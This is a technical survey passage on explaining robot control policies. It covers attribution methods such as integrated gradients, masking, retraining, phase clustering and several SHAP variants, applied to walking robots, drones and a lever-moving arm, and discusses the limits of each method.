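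The four groups are less strictly separated than their names suggest. All of them are computed from the whole image, which already shows the result of the last action, so controllable content can end up in an "uncontrollable" group. More importantly, the planner predicts rewards with a different part of the network, which can use all four groups, so a background detail in a group labelled irrelevant could still change the plan.

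### Are these designs intrinsically interpretable?

Unlike AWaVO's attribution score, a dedicated variable helps produce the controller's action. To explain the action, people must also be able to interpret the variable, but RMA's consists of eight numbers with no known meaning. A payload can also affect the action through the body's tilt and joint angles, which the policy receives directly.

The robot arm comes closer, but the small network that translates its code into payload and friction exists only during training. An engineer who wanted those values from the working arm would have to keep that network and run it on the code. This is still decoding, although training has made the code easy to decode. The quadrotor's force estimate needs no decoder and is the best candidate for a readable part of a controller. But, as with the wind-aware drone, the estimate doesn't show how the policy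 uses it.

These controllers are therefore better described as easy to test than as interpretable, since an experimenter can overwrite the variable directly. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) did this with a simulated agent whose policy has learned components multiplied by a few coefficients. Changing the coefficients changed the agent's direction in an orderly way, and also its speed, although they had not been trained to control speed. The coefficients encode the task rather than a hidden condition such as wind, but the same test would work for either. The paper also reports, without showing the results, that this orderly control was not achievable when the policy received the same information as an ordinary input. RMA, PA-LOCO, the robot arm and the quadrotor all use an ordinary input.

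## Which sensors a walking robot relies on, tested by retraining

Unlike RMA's code, most of a walking robot's inputs have a known physical meaning, such as joint angle or body tilt, so an engineer can find out which ones the robot's actions depend on without first training a decoder. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ranked the inputs of several policies for the A1, the four-legged robot that RMA controls. They then trained new policies on only the top-ranked inputs. All the tests took place in simulation, but a real A1 could measure or estimate every one of these inputs, so none of them is a hidden factor.

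The practical aim was to find out which sensors a robot can do without. Retraining suits that aim well, but it gives much weaker evidence about which sensors an existing policy uses.

### Nine signals and three skills

The policies received 64 numbers, grouped into nine signals. Four signals describe the body, with three numbers each: its position, its linear velocity, its angular velocity, and the direction of gravity relative to it, which shows how far it is tilting. Three signals give the positions (angles), velocities and torques of the joints, with 12 numbers each. The last two signals are the positions of the feet (12 numbers) and their contact with the ground (4).

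Yu and colleagues trained one policy each for balance recovery, trotting and bounding. Balance recovery means getting up after a fall, for instance when the robot is lying on its back. In trotting, diagonal pairs of legs move together, and in bounding, the front legs move as one pair and the rear legs as another. The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal, (sin 2πφ, cos 2πφ), where φ goes from 0 to 1 during each stride.

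### The saliency formula

A plain gradient, like the one Lee and colleagues computed for ANYmal's past readings, can miss an important input. Suppose a command rises with a signal x until it reaches a limit, so that a = min(x, 1). At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although the command would be zero without the signal. The method called *integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x̂ to the actual input x:

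G_i = (x_i − x̂_i) · (1/p) Σ_{k=1}^{p} ∂F(x̂ + (k/p)(x − x̂)) / ∂x_i

Here F is the action. Yu and colleagues use p = 25 steps and a reference of all zeros. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest, so G is about 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole command. With several inputs, the values of G add up to approximately F(x) − F(x̂).

The next step converts these results into saliency values between 0 and 1 for each of the 64 numbers at each moment. Combining the values over the whole motion, and over the numbers that belong to one signal, gives that signal's importance I_o. Its relative importance is its share of the total:

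r_o = I_o / Σ_j I_j

All zeros is a questionable reference for a robot. The gravity signal always has length 1, so it can never read all zeros, and the path from the reference passes through inputs that never occurred in training. A joint angle of zero is a particular pose, not an absence of information. When the body is level, the two horizontal components of gravity are zero, so their integrated gradients are also zero, even if the policy would react strongly to a tilt.

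### The ranking

The four highest-ranked signals were joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity, which together had about 80% of the relative importance. Joint positions consist of 12 numbers, but that alone doesn't explain their high rank, since joint velocities, joint torques and foot positions have just as many and ranked low. The same four signals also ranked highest for trotting and bounding on ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres, and at one, two and five strides per second.

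The ranking leaves out the clock. When Yu and colleagues included it, its relative importance was 28% for trotting and 38% for bounding, higher than any sensor signal's. So for these two skills, the 80% is a share of the sensors' contribution only, and a good part of each command depends on the time within the stride.

A policy may also get the information in a low-ranked signal from other signals. Foot positions follow from the joint angles and body tilt, two of the top-ranked signals, so a policy could work them out from those and barely use the foot-position input.

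### Policies trained on fewer signals

For the retraining test, Yu and colleagues chose slightly different signals for each skill and compared the new policies with the full ones on five measures, in ten scenarios:

| Skill | Signals kept | Average performance relative to the full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | joint positions, gravity | 94.7% |
| Trotting | joint positions, gravity, linear velocity, clock | 99.1% |
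| Bounding | joint positions, gravity, linear and angular velocity, clock | 93.7% |

With the four signals and the clock, the simulated A1 also learned two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57.

The comparison is imperfect because the full policies began each training episode in a random pose, while the new ones began in poses the researchers had designed for the skill, such as typical moments of a trot. When the researchers replayed the motions of both kinds of policy without feedback, those of the new policies were usually more stable, which the researchers attribute to the designed poses. Some of the new policies' good performance in the table may therefore come from the starting poses, which could have been checked by training full policies from the same poses.

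The researchers also trained policies on the five low-ranked signals alone. These policies reached only 11.7% of the full policies' forward velocity in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. But in balance recovery, the policy they selected performed about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often.

The robot can thus get up using joint positions and gravity, or using five other signals. Because either set is sufficient, showing that a set is sufficient doesn't establish that the original policy used it. That policy had access to all nine signals and might have used either set or a mixture.

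The failures in trotting and bounding are more informative about the original policies. If no policy can trot well using only the five low-ranked signals, the original trotting policy must have used at least one of the others. Even this inference assumes that the new policies failed because they lacked information, but training can fail for other reasons.

In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) retrained a walking policy for the G1, a humanoid, without its inertial sensor. The sensor had supplied the direction of gravity and the angular velocity, signals that ranked high for the A1. Without them, the robot stayed up in 90.4% of simulated push tests, compared with 96.1% when it had the sensor, and followed speed commands less precisely. The new policy also walked and recovered from pushes on the real robot, so it evidently got enough information about its balance from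 its joints and its previous commands. The G1 is a different machine from the A1, but the result shows that a new policy can easily replace a signal that an older policy may have depended on.

Retraining can also reveal important inputs that were left out of a ranking. *Acrobotics* (2025) retrained a four-legged robot's parkour policy with one input at a time set to zero. Performance fell most without linear velocity, joint positions or the previous action. The first two results agree with the A1 ranking, but the previous action was not among the nine signals ranked there.

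### Masking the original policy

*Masking* tests which inputs an existing policy uses by replacing one of them while keeping the network fixed. Al Tasim and Sun did this when they set their drone's wind inputs to zero. Masking examines the existing policy rather than a retrained one, but it can create inputs that the policy did not encounter in training.

Suppose we freeze the A1's joint-position input at a standing pose while the robot trots. The joint velocities and foot positions still indicate a stride, but the joint positions indicate a robot standing still. No real motion produces this combination, so the network was not trained to respond to it. If the robot falls, the cause could be the missing joint positions or the contradictory input.

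The second cause can account for most of the drop in performance, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found with image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of each image. A new network trained on images with the same amount missing reached 63.5%, so the remaining tenth of each image still contained most of the information needed.

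Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing inputs and retraining as the standard way to test importance rankings. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is a different model, so findings about it might not hold for the original. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original very likely used the removed inputs. If accuracy does not drop, that may only mean that other inputs contain the same information. The A1 results fit this pattern.

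A milder form of masking replaces an input with a real value from another situation. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* to test robots that imitate the movements of people and dogs. Their policy has two encoders for the movement to be copied, one for its rhythms and one for everything else. At every control step, the researchers shuffled one encoder's output among 1,000 simulated robots performing different motions, so each robot received a real encoder output for the wrong motion.

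On the humanoid, shuffling the rhythm encoder's output left the average joint error at 0.204 radians, while shuffling the other encoder's output raised it to 0.223, so the policy was hardly using the rhythm encoder. Yet a humanoid policy trained with only the rhythm encoder did nearly as well as policies trained with both (0.221 radians against 0.215). Someone who relied on retraining alone could have concluded that the original policy relied on the rhythms. On the four-legged robot, by contrast, shuffling showed that most of the useful information came from the rhythm encoder.

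Shuffling doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a value that is normal on its own can still be inconsistent with the other inputs. Shapley calculations have the same problem when they leave out inputs.

### Different signals at different moments

The A1 ranking averages over a whole motion, so it doesn't show the changes that Yu and colleagues observed within a motion. During balance recovery, gravity mattered most while the robot was turning over, and joint positions mattered most while it was standing up. During trotting and bounding, the most important signal alternated between joint positions and linear velocity within each stride.

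In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) divide a motion into phases before asking what matters. They studied a trained policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, which receives 17 measurements and outputs six joint torques. They recorded 5,000 time steps, placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map, and grouped them into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which cluster comes next:

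H = −Σ_i p(i) Σ_j p(j | i) log p(j | i)

where p(i) is the share of time steps in cluster i, and p(j | i) is the probability that the next step is in cluster j. If each cluster always led to the same next one, H would be zero.

The minimum was at ten clusters, which form two cycles. In the shorter cycle, phases 0 to 5, the runner lands on its front leg, pulls its rear leg forward, leans back and takes off again. The longer cycle continues through phases 6 to 9, in which the runner lands and jumps again. After phase 5, the runner went to phase 0 in 276 cases and to phase 6 in 244.

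For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a model that approximates each torque as a sum of separate curves, one per measurement:

a = Σ_i f_i(s_i) + b

The size of each f_i shows how much that measurement contributes. In phase 0, with the runner in the air, its height, vertical speed and thigh angles contributed most. In phase 2, after the front leg had landed, the body's pitch velocity (how fast it is tipping forward or back) and the speed of the rear thigh strongly affected the torque on the front foot. In phase 5, pitch velocity contributed much more when the runner was about to enter phase 6 than when it was about to return to phase 0.

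An average over the whole run could easily hide this, because phase 5 takes up only about 11% of the time steps. If pitch velocity had an importance of 60% in that phase and 5% in all the others, its average would be 0.11 × 60 + 0.89 × 5 ≈ 11%. It would rank well below height with a steady 20%, although it matters three times as much as height when the two cycles separate. Yasui and colleagues make the same argument, but they overstate it when they write that pitch velocity is important only in phase 5, since their results also list it among the main influences in phases 2 and 4.

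They also conclude that the policy switches between the cycles according to pitch velocity, but they didn't test this. They sorted the phase 5 states by which phase came next, and the runner was leaning further back in those that led to phase 6. The lean and the rotation might carry the body into the longer cycle whatever the policy did. One could check by changing only the pitch-velocity input during phase 5 and seeing whether the next phase changes. The fitted models are also imperfect copies of the policy, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.90 depending on the phase. Each is a sum of separate curves, so it can't represent interactions between measurements.

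The phases themselves come from recorded motion, so they don't show that the network represents phases internally. Almost any running body repeats a cycle.

*Mind the Phase* gives another example of a misleading average. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) compared two network designs for Spot, a four-legged robot. They calculated the effective rank of each policy's sensitivities, which is roughly the number of independent ways its actions respond to its inputs. Over all states, the two designs scored almost the same, 9.77 and 9.85. But the first design scored 1.36 higher when most feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while the second design's scores differed by only 0.11.

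Rankings can also change with the terrain. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) found that joint positions had more influence on a walking robot's policy as the terrain became more complex, while a simplified description of the robot's motion had less. The A1's top four signals were the same on flat ground and on small bumps, but they might differ on stairs.

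### From a sensor to a push

Suppose the A1 steps sideways after someone shoves it, and linear velocity ranks as important. The ranking doesn't show whether the push caused the step, because a slip, a shifting load or a turn can change the same velocity reading.

A push can also reach the policy through several signals at once. One of the less obvious signals, described by Bhatt and colleagues and also used by RMA, is the gap between a joint's commanded and actual angle. A push changes this gap. A ranking would include this information under "joint positions", together with everything else joint positions are useful for.

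Some rankings include an input meant to represent outside conditions. *HWC-Loco* (2025) applied integrated gradients to a humanoid's policies, whose inputs included a learned variable for the environment. That variable mattered more to the policy that makes high-level decisions than to the one that recovers the robot's balance. Ranking such a variable comes closer to identifying an outside cause, but as with RMA's code, one would still have to establish what the variable represents.

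To explain how a push caused a robot to step, we need to know how the push changed the sensor readings and how those changes altered the command. Running the same motion in a simulator with and without the push can show how the readings changed. Integrated gradients can then show how each change contributed to the command, if the reference is the reading from the run without the push instead of zero. The attributions will add up to approximately the change in the command that the push caused at that moment.

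The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of sensor readings by importance. Suppose the sideways command is a = −2v − θ, where v is sideways velocity and θ is tilt. The robot is standing on a slope with θ = 0.3, and a push raises v from 0 to 0.1, so the command changes from −0.3 to −0.5. With a zero reference, tilt contributes −0.3 and velocity −0.2, so tilt seems more important. With the unpushed run as the reference, tilt contributes nothing and velocity contributes the whole change of −0.2. Comparing with the unpushed run works best just after the push, because the two runs soon reach different points in the stride and then differ for other reasons.

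## Drones and a robot arm explained with Shapley values

Integrated gradients divide a command among a policy's inputs by following a single path from a reference to the actual situation. Shapley values divide it by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each input makes to the command. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among cooperating players. For a robot, the players are the inputs and the earnings are the command.

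Let N be the set of n factors, and let v(S) be the command when only the factors in the set S are present. The Shapley value of factor i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is the change in the command when factor i is added to the factors in S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

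The toy drone has two factors and therefore two orders, each with a weight of ½. Adding the wind changes its command by −1.0 if the wind comes first and by −1.4 if the obstacle is already there. The obstacle changes it by −0.5 or −0.9. So

φ_wind = ½ · (−1.0) + ½ · (−1.4) = −1.2

φ_obstacle = ½ · (−0.5) + ½ · (−0.9) = −0.7

and the two shares add up to the whole command, −1.9.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) restates for policies. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never changes anything must get zero. Two factors that always make the same difference must get equal shares. If one controller's command is a weighted sum of two other controllers' commands, its shares must be the same weighted sum of their shares. Wind and obstacle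 enter the drone's interaction term, −0.4·w·o, in the same way, so each gets half of it.

This even split is a convention rather than a fact about the drone. An engineer who wants to know what the drone would have done without the wind needs one of the two differences, 1.0 or 1.4, but the Shapley value is their average.

### What SHAP does with a missing input

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually fills the slots of the missing inputs with values from a background dataset, such as records of other flights, and averages the resulting commands. The shares then add up to the difference between the actual command and the average command over the background. The choice of background can change them a great deal, even though the controller and the situation stay the same:

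| Background for the toy drone | Average command | Wind's share | Obstacle's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, empty air | 0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Wind on half the flights and, independently, obstacles on half | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| Wind on every flight, obstacles on half | −1.45 | 0 | −0.45 |

If every background flight had wind, replacing the wind input with another recorded value changes nothing, so the wind's share is zero. An engineer who used background flights from a windy week would therefore conclude that the wind didn't matter, even though the drone was leaning hard against it.

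For a drone, calm and empty air is a single reference input with a clear physical meaning, and most people who ask what the wind did are comparing against it. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) prefer an average over data, because a single reference can be arbitrary. That is reasonable for their example, a model that predicts salaries, where no person is an obvious reference.

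The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ sets. Eight inputs have 256, while the 64 inputs of the A1's walking policies have about 18 billion billion. According to Saulières, studies of reinforcement learning have mainly used two approximations:

- *KernelSHAP* tries a sample of the sets and fits a linear model that predicts the command from which inputs are present. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The fit gives most weight to sets with very few or nearly all inputs, which isolate the effect of single inputs best. With eight inputs, a set of one counts 20 times as much as a set of four.
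- *DeepSHAP* works only on neural networks. It compares the network's activations for the actual input with those for a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers in one sweep. This is fast, and the shares add up correctly, but the method treats the nonlinear parts of the network only approximately.

### A drone that steers by depth images

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) was an early attempt to explain a drone's actions with SHAP. A simulated quadrotor learned to fly through a field of large stones to a goal 70 metres away. Its policy received a depth image, which shows the distance to whatever is in front of the camera, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, the horizontal and vertical speed, and the turning rate. The policy set the forward speed,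 climbing speed and turning rate, and reached the goal on about 75% of flights. Wind was not an input and the obstacles were visible in the image, so the explanation didn't have to account for a hidden factor.

One part of the network condenses the depth image into a short list of features. He et al. used DeepSHAP to calculate how much each of these features and each of the six numbers contributed to each command. They also made a heat map for each command by adding up maps of where each feature was active in the image, weighted by the feature's Shapley value.

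On one flight, as the drone approached a stone, the policy issued commands that the system described as slowing down, climbing and turning right. DeepSHAP attributed all three mainly to image features. A feature active at the stone's left and right edges contributed most to slowing down. Another, which covered the stone and some ground, contributed to the climb, and one at the right edge, next to open space, contributed to the turn. Over 20 flights (2,858 time steps), the image features contributed most to forward speed, and the angle to the goal contributed most to turning.

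These results are plausible, but people inferred the meaning of each image feature by looking at where it was active. One could check these interpretations by moving the stone's edge in the simulator and seeing whether the feature and the turn both change with it.

The choice of reference also makes the wording of the explanations misleading. The reference was a motionless drone facing the goal with no obstacle in view, where the policy commanded 3.71 metres per second forward and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The system described any speed command noticeably below this forward speed as "slow down", so it reported "slow down" at the start of the flight, when the drone had presumably hardly begun to move. "Slower than the policy would fly in open space" would have been accurate. The system also never explains the slight right turn in open space, which has no obvious reason, because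 the turn is part of the reference.

He and his colleagues admit that some explanations don't make sense, and they blame imperfect training of the policy. They also call attribution "pretty shallow" because it doesn't explain how the network combines its inputs. They later flew a real drone around a tree, but they used a network retrained in a different simulator and with only two commands, so the explanations above don't describe it.

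### Quadcopters in wind

In *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* (2025), Andres, Martinez and colleagues trained policies that differed in training conditions or inputs. In simulation, each policy had to fly four routes, including a circle and a zigzag, and pass within half a metre of every waypoint. In the windy tests, the wind blew at 10 metres per second and changed direction at random.

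The standard policy received 15 numbers describing the drone's orientation, rotation rate, velocity and position, and the direction and distance to the next waypoint. Wind was not among them, so it was a hidden factor for this policy. In some variants, the simulator added the wind vector as an input, which is equivalent to giving the drone a perfect wind sensor.

Training conditions strongly affected performance. The standard policy, trained without wind, completed 82% of the windy routes. One of the policies trained in 10-metre-per-second wind completed 97%, but in calm air it needed about 40% more time steps than the standard policy. The best policy in wind completed every route. It had apparently also trained without wind, but had to pass within 10 centimetres of each waypoint. A policy can therefore cope with strong wind without training in it, presumably by correcting small position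 errors quickly, much as a conventional controller does. Adding the wind vector also made flights in wind more reliable, without reducing performance in calm air.

Andres and colleagues applied SHAP to the trained policies and found that the training set-up changed which inputs mattered. An engineer therefore can't carry an attribution over from one trained policy to another, even if both fly the same drone on the same routes. Some of the difference may also come from the background data. If each policy's background consists of its own flights, a policy that keeps closer to its route has smaller velocity errors in its background, so the same velocity reading will get a different attribution.

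For the policies without a wind input, SHAP can attribute the wind's influence only to the readings it affects, such as tilt, velocity and the distance to the waypoint. A high SHAP value for sideways velocity might reflect a gust, a sharp corner in the route or both. A replay of the flight without wind could serve as the reference, like the unpushed run for the walking robot, and separate the two causes.

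The variants with a wind input are only a little easier to interpret, because the wind vector is measured relative to the drone's orientation. If the drone turns by 90 degrees, a headwind becomes a crosswind even though the wind itself hasn't changed. If the drone tilts by 20 degrees into a horizontal wind of 10 metres per second, the wind vector also gains a component of about 3.4 metres per second along the drone's vertical axis. Part of any credit given to "wind" could therefore belong to the drone's orientation. Al Tasim and Sun's drone estimates the wind's north and east components, which would avoid this problem.

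### Three ways to leave out the wind

Wind and tilt usually occur together, and SHAP has three main versions that treat such dependent inputs differently. Suppose the wind blows on half of all flights and always tilts the drone, so that the wind w and the tilt θ are either both 1 or both 0 in every record. One controller, u = −θ, reads only the tilt. Another, u = −w, has a wind sensor and ignores the tilt. In wind, both command −1. The average command is −0.5, which leaves −0.5 to divide between the two factors:

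| Version | Shares for u = −θ | Shares for u = −w |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | wind 0, tilt −0.5 | wind −0.5, tilt 0 |
| On-manifold | wind −0.25, tilt −0.25 | wind −0.25, tilt −0.25 |
| Causal | wind −0.25, tilt −0.25 | wind −0.5, tilt 0 |

The *manifold* is the set of input combinations that really occur. *Off-manifold* SHAP, the usual version, fills an empty slot with any recorded value, even if it doesn't fit the other inputs. Because of this, it correctly identifies the input that each controller reads in this example, but it can never credit a wind that isn't an input.

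*On-manifold* SHAP replaces a missing input with values consistent with the known inputs. Since the tilt and the wind can each be inferred from the other, each gets half the credit for both controllers. These shares measure how much each input helps predict the command, so they can't distinguish a controller that uses the wind from one that ignores it.

*Causal* SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where f is the policy. It sets the factors in S to their values and lets the physical consequences follow. For example, setting the wind changes the drone's tilt, but setting the tilt doesn't change the wind. This is the only version that gives the wind some credit when it acts through the tilt and gives the tilt none when the controller doesn't use it. It requires a correct causal model and the wind's value, which is easy to get in a simulator even if the policy never receives it.

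Even so, causal SHAP gives the wind only half the credit for u = −θ, because the wind adds nothing when the tilt comes first in the order. An engineer who asks what the wind did to the command would expect −0.5, because the wind caused the tilt. Leaving the tilt off the list of factors would give that answer, so an effect should be left out when the question is only about its cause.

Janzing and colleagues also call the off-manifold version an intervention, which can be confusing because, as Taufiq and colleagues explain, the two kinds of intervention act on different things. Janzing and colleagues overwrite the number that enters the network and leave the other readings as they were, as if someone had tampered with a drone's wind sensor. Causal SHAP changes the physical quantity, so the other readings change too, as if someone had switched on a fan.

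### An arm that moves a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the off-manifold and causal versions of Shapley values on a small real robot arm. The arm had learned in simulation to move a lever from one random angle to another. Its policy received eight inputs, all of them measured or given: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The policy had four outputs, one for each joint and one that opened or closed the gripper.

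These inputs depend on each other because the joint angles largely determine where the gripper is. KernelSHAP, the off-manifold method in the comparison, can combine the joint angles of a folded arm with the gripper position of an outstretched one. Remman and colleagues had to supply an ordering of causes for causal SHAP. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and its distances to the lever, and finally the lever's current angle.

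They recorded 15 runs on the real arm and examined three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping or pulling the lever. The remaining runs served as background. KernelSHAP gave more importance to the gripper's distances from the lever, which made up over half of the total importance for three of the four outputs during the pull. Causal SHAP generally gave more to the joint angles. Both methods used the same policy, moments and background, so their results differ only because they handle dependent inputs differently.

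Remman and colleagues favour the causal version because its explanations agree better with human intuition. They argue that joint angles should rank high, since it is hard to control a joint without knowing its position. But people with that intuition also wrote the ordering, which moves credit towards the inputs at its top, so the agreement is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the policy. Changing each joint angle and distance slightly, one at a time, and seeing how the output changes would test which of them the policy uses.

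When the arm grasped the lever, KernelSHAP ranked the lever's current angle highest, while causal SHAP ranked it lowest overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since grasping the lever depends on its position. They suggest that causal SHAP assigned the angle's importance to inputs higher in its causal ordering.

The ordering was also probably wrong at that moment. It treats the arm's position as a cause of the lever's angle, which is right once the arm is moving the lever. Before the grasp, the lever is still at its random starting angle and the policy has steered the arm towards it, so the lever affects the arm's position. Any controller that reacts to its surroundings creates loops like this, so a single ordering for a whole task will often be wrong for part of it.

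Remman and colleagues identify two further problems. The target angle has no influence on the other inputs, but the software requires it to have a place in the ordering. This did little harm, because both methods gave the target angle about the same importance. The software also forced them to treat the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, though they may not be one.

### Fooling the off-manifold version

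Like masking, off-manifold SHAP tests a policy on situations that never happen, and someone can exploit this to hide what a model does. Taufiq and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built models that relied only on a sensitive attribute, such as race, when given realistic data. The models behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that SHAP produces, and the resulting Shapley values showed no contribution from the sensitive attribute.

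A drone controller could likewise follow its wind sensor whenever wind and tilt roughly agree, as they do on every real flight, and follow the tilt whenever they clearly disagree. Wind and tilt would disagree in many of SHAP's artificial combinations, so SHAP would give the tilt credit that belongs to the wind sensor. Few engineers would build such a controller on purpose, but a network never trained on strong wind with a level drone might respond to it in any way, and its Shapley values would include that response.

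On-manifold SHAP avoids the impossible combinations but is hard to compute. The simplest method averages over the records that match the known inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) discusses a failure of this method that would affect almost any robot. Sensor readings have many decimal places, so usually no other record has exactly the same tilt. A single reading then identifies the whole record, and every input gets the same share. For the standard quadcopter policy of Andres and colleagues, each of the 15 inputs would get one fifteenth, whatever the policy did.

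Yeh and colleagues also argue that on-manifold values can be manipulated where data is sparse, and propose multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues object that the result no longer explains the model. In their counterexample, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so the product depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives x₁ no credit, although the model depends only on x₁.

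Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, intervenes on the known inputs but discards any combination outside a chosen set of realistic ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

where Z is the realistic set, which in practice comes from a second model trained to recognise realistic inputs. Changing the policy's behaviour outside Z no longer affects the explanation. This should work well for inputs that are loosely related. If wind and tilt always match, however, Z contains only matching pairs, and ManifoldShap gives each of them half the credit for both example controllers, just as the on-manifold version does. When two inputs never separate in realistic data, only an unrealistic test can reveal which one a policy reads.

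### Explaining commands, results or predictions

All the attributions so far concern commands. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that one might explain about an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

- *Behaviour* is what the agent does. For a robot with continuous commands, the quantity to divide among the inputs is the average command in a given state.
- *Outcomes* are what the behaviour achieves, usually measured as the expected total reward from a given state onwards.
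- *Predictions* are estimates of that reward, such as those of a critic network.

An input can matter for one of these and not for another. Suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction where both roads are equally long, and turns right because a sign points right. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the trip.

The distinction exposes a mistake in some earlier work, which tried to explain an agent by applying SHAP to its *value function*, its prediction of future reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows with a small example that the resulting SHAP values don't explain how well the agent performs. An agent moves on a two-by-two grid and reaches a goal by going north from the upper row. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward and reaching the goal adds 10, so the total is 8 from the lower row and 9 from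 the upper row. Going north is always best, and the agent always does it.

When the agent is in the lower row, its row coordinate, y, has a Shapley value of −0.5. With neither coordinate known, the predicted reward is 8.5, the average over the four squares, and learning y lowers it to 8. Knowing only the column leaves the prediction at 8.5, and learning y then lowers it to 8 as well. The agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it knows its row, so y contributes nothing to its performance, even though the negative value suggests that knowing the row makes the agent do worse.

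The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted reward is zero in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. But an agent that couldn't see two of its opponent's marks in a row wouldn't block them and would lose.

Both errors occur because the value function predicts reward for an agent that keeps acting with full information, so hiding an input from the prediction doesn't change what the agent does. Beechey and colleagues instead hide the input from the policy. In the state being explained, the agent acts only on the remaining inputs, by averaging its usual behaviour over all the states that match them. It acts normally in every other state, and v(S) is the total reward it then receives. With this method, y has a value of zero on the four squares, and the opponent's two marks have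 the highest values in noughts and crosses.

Al Tasim and Sun hid the wind estimate from their wind-aware drone's policy and measured the increase in tracking error, which is close to explaining outcomes. The SHAP studies of the two drones and the arm explain behaviour, so a high SHAP value doesn't mean that the drone would miss its waypoint without that input.

Beechey and colleagues also criticise earlier studies, including the lever study and later work by He's group, for implicitly assuming that inputs are independent. The criticism is fair for KernelSHAP but overlooks the causal half of the lever study, which was designed to drop that assumption. The on-manifold version they chose has the weakness described above. In another example, a car visits two junctions, and either the arrow on the sign or the distance written below it is enough to identify each one. Arrow and distance then get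 equal credit for the turn, even if the car's program reads only the arrow. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. Both points are reasonable, but an engineer looking for a faulty sensor needs to know which reading the policy used.

### The cost and accuracy of FastSVERL

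Explaining outcomes exactly takes a great deal of computation, because hiding each set of inputs in each state creates a slightly different agent, whose total reward has to be computed. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster method, FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values.

To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from a state with some inputs masked. Since it can't distinguish states that differ only in the masked inputs, it learns the average of their action probabilities, which is the v(S) in the Shapley formula. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all inputs at once, and a final correction spreads any remaining error evenly so that the values add up to the correct total. After training, each explanation takes a single pass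 through the second network. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the total reward when the agent acts with some inputs masked in one state.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks' accuracy on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, for which they could compute exact answers. Each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be noticeable next to shares like the 0.25 in the road-sign example, though the actual errors may be much smaller. Errors also accumulated when one network learned from another's estimates, making it less accurate than a network that learned from exact values.

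The number of training updates needed did not clearly increase across versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The masked network needed about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the Shapley network about 0.7 to 0.8 million. No exact answers exist for games of this size, so the low final error shows only that the Shapley network had learned to explain the masked network's estimates, which might be wrong.

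A simpler variant does not use the masked network. Whenever training needs v(S), it picks one random state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's action probability in that state. Each value is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over many updates. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

FastSVERL can also keep its explanations up to date while the policy is still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the policy improved quickly, but with ten or more it stayed fairly low.

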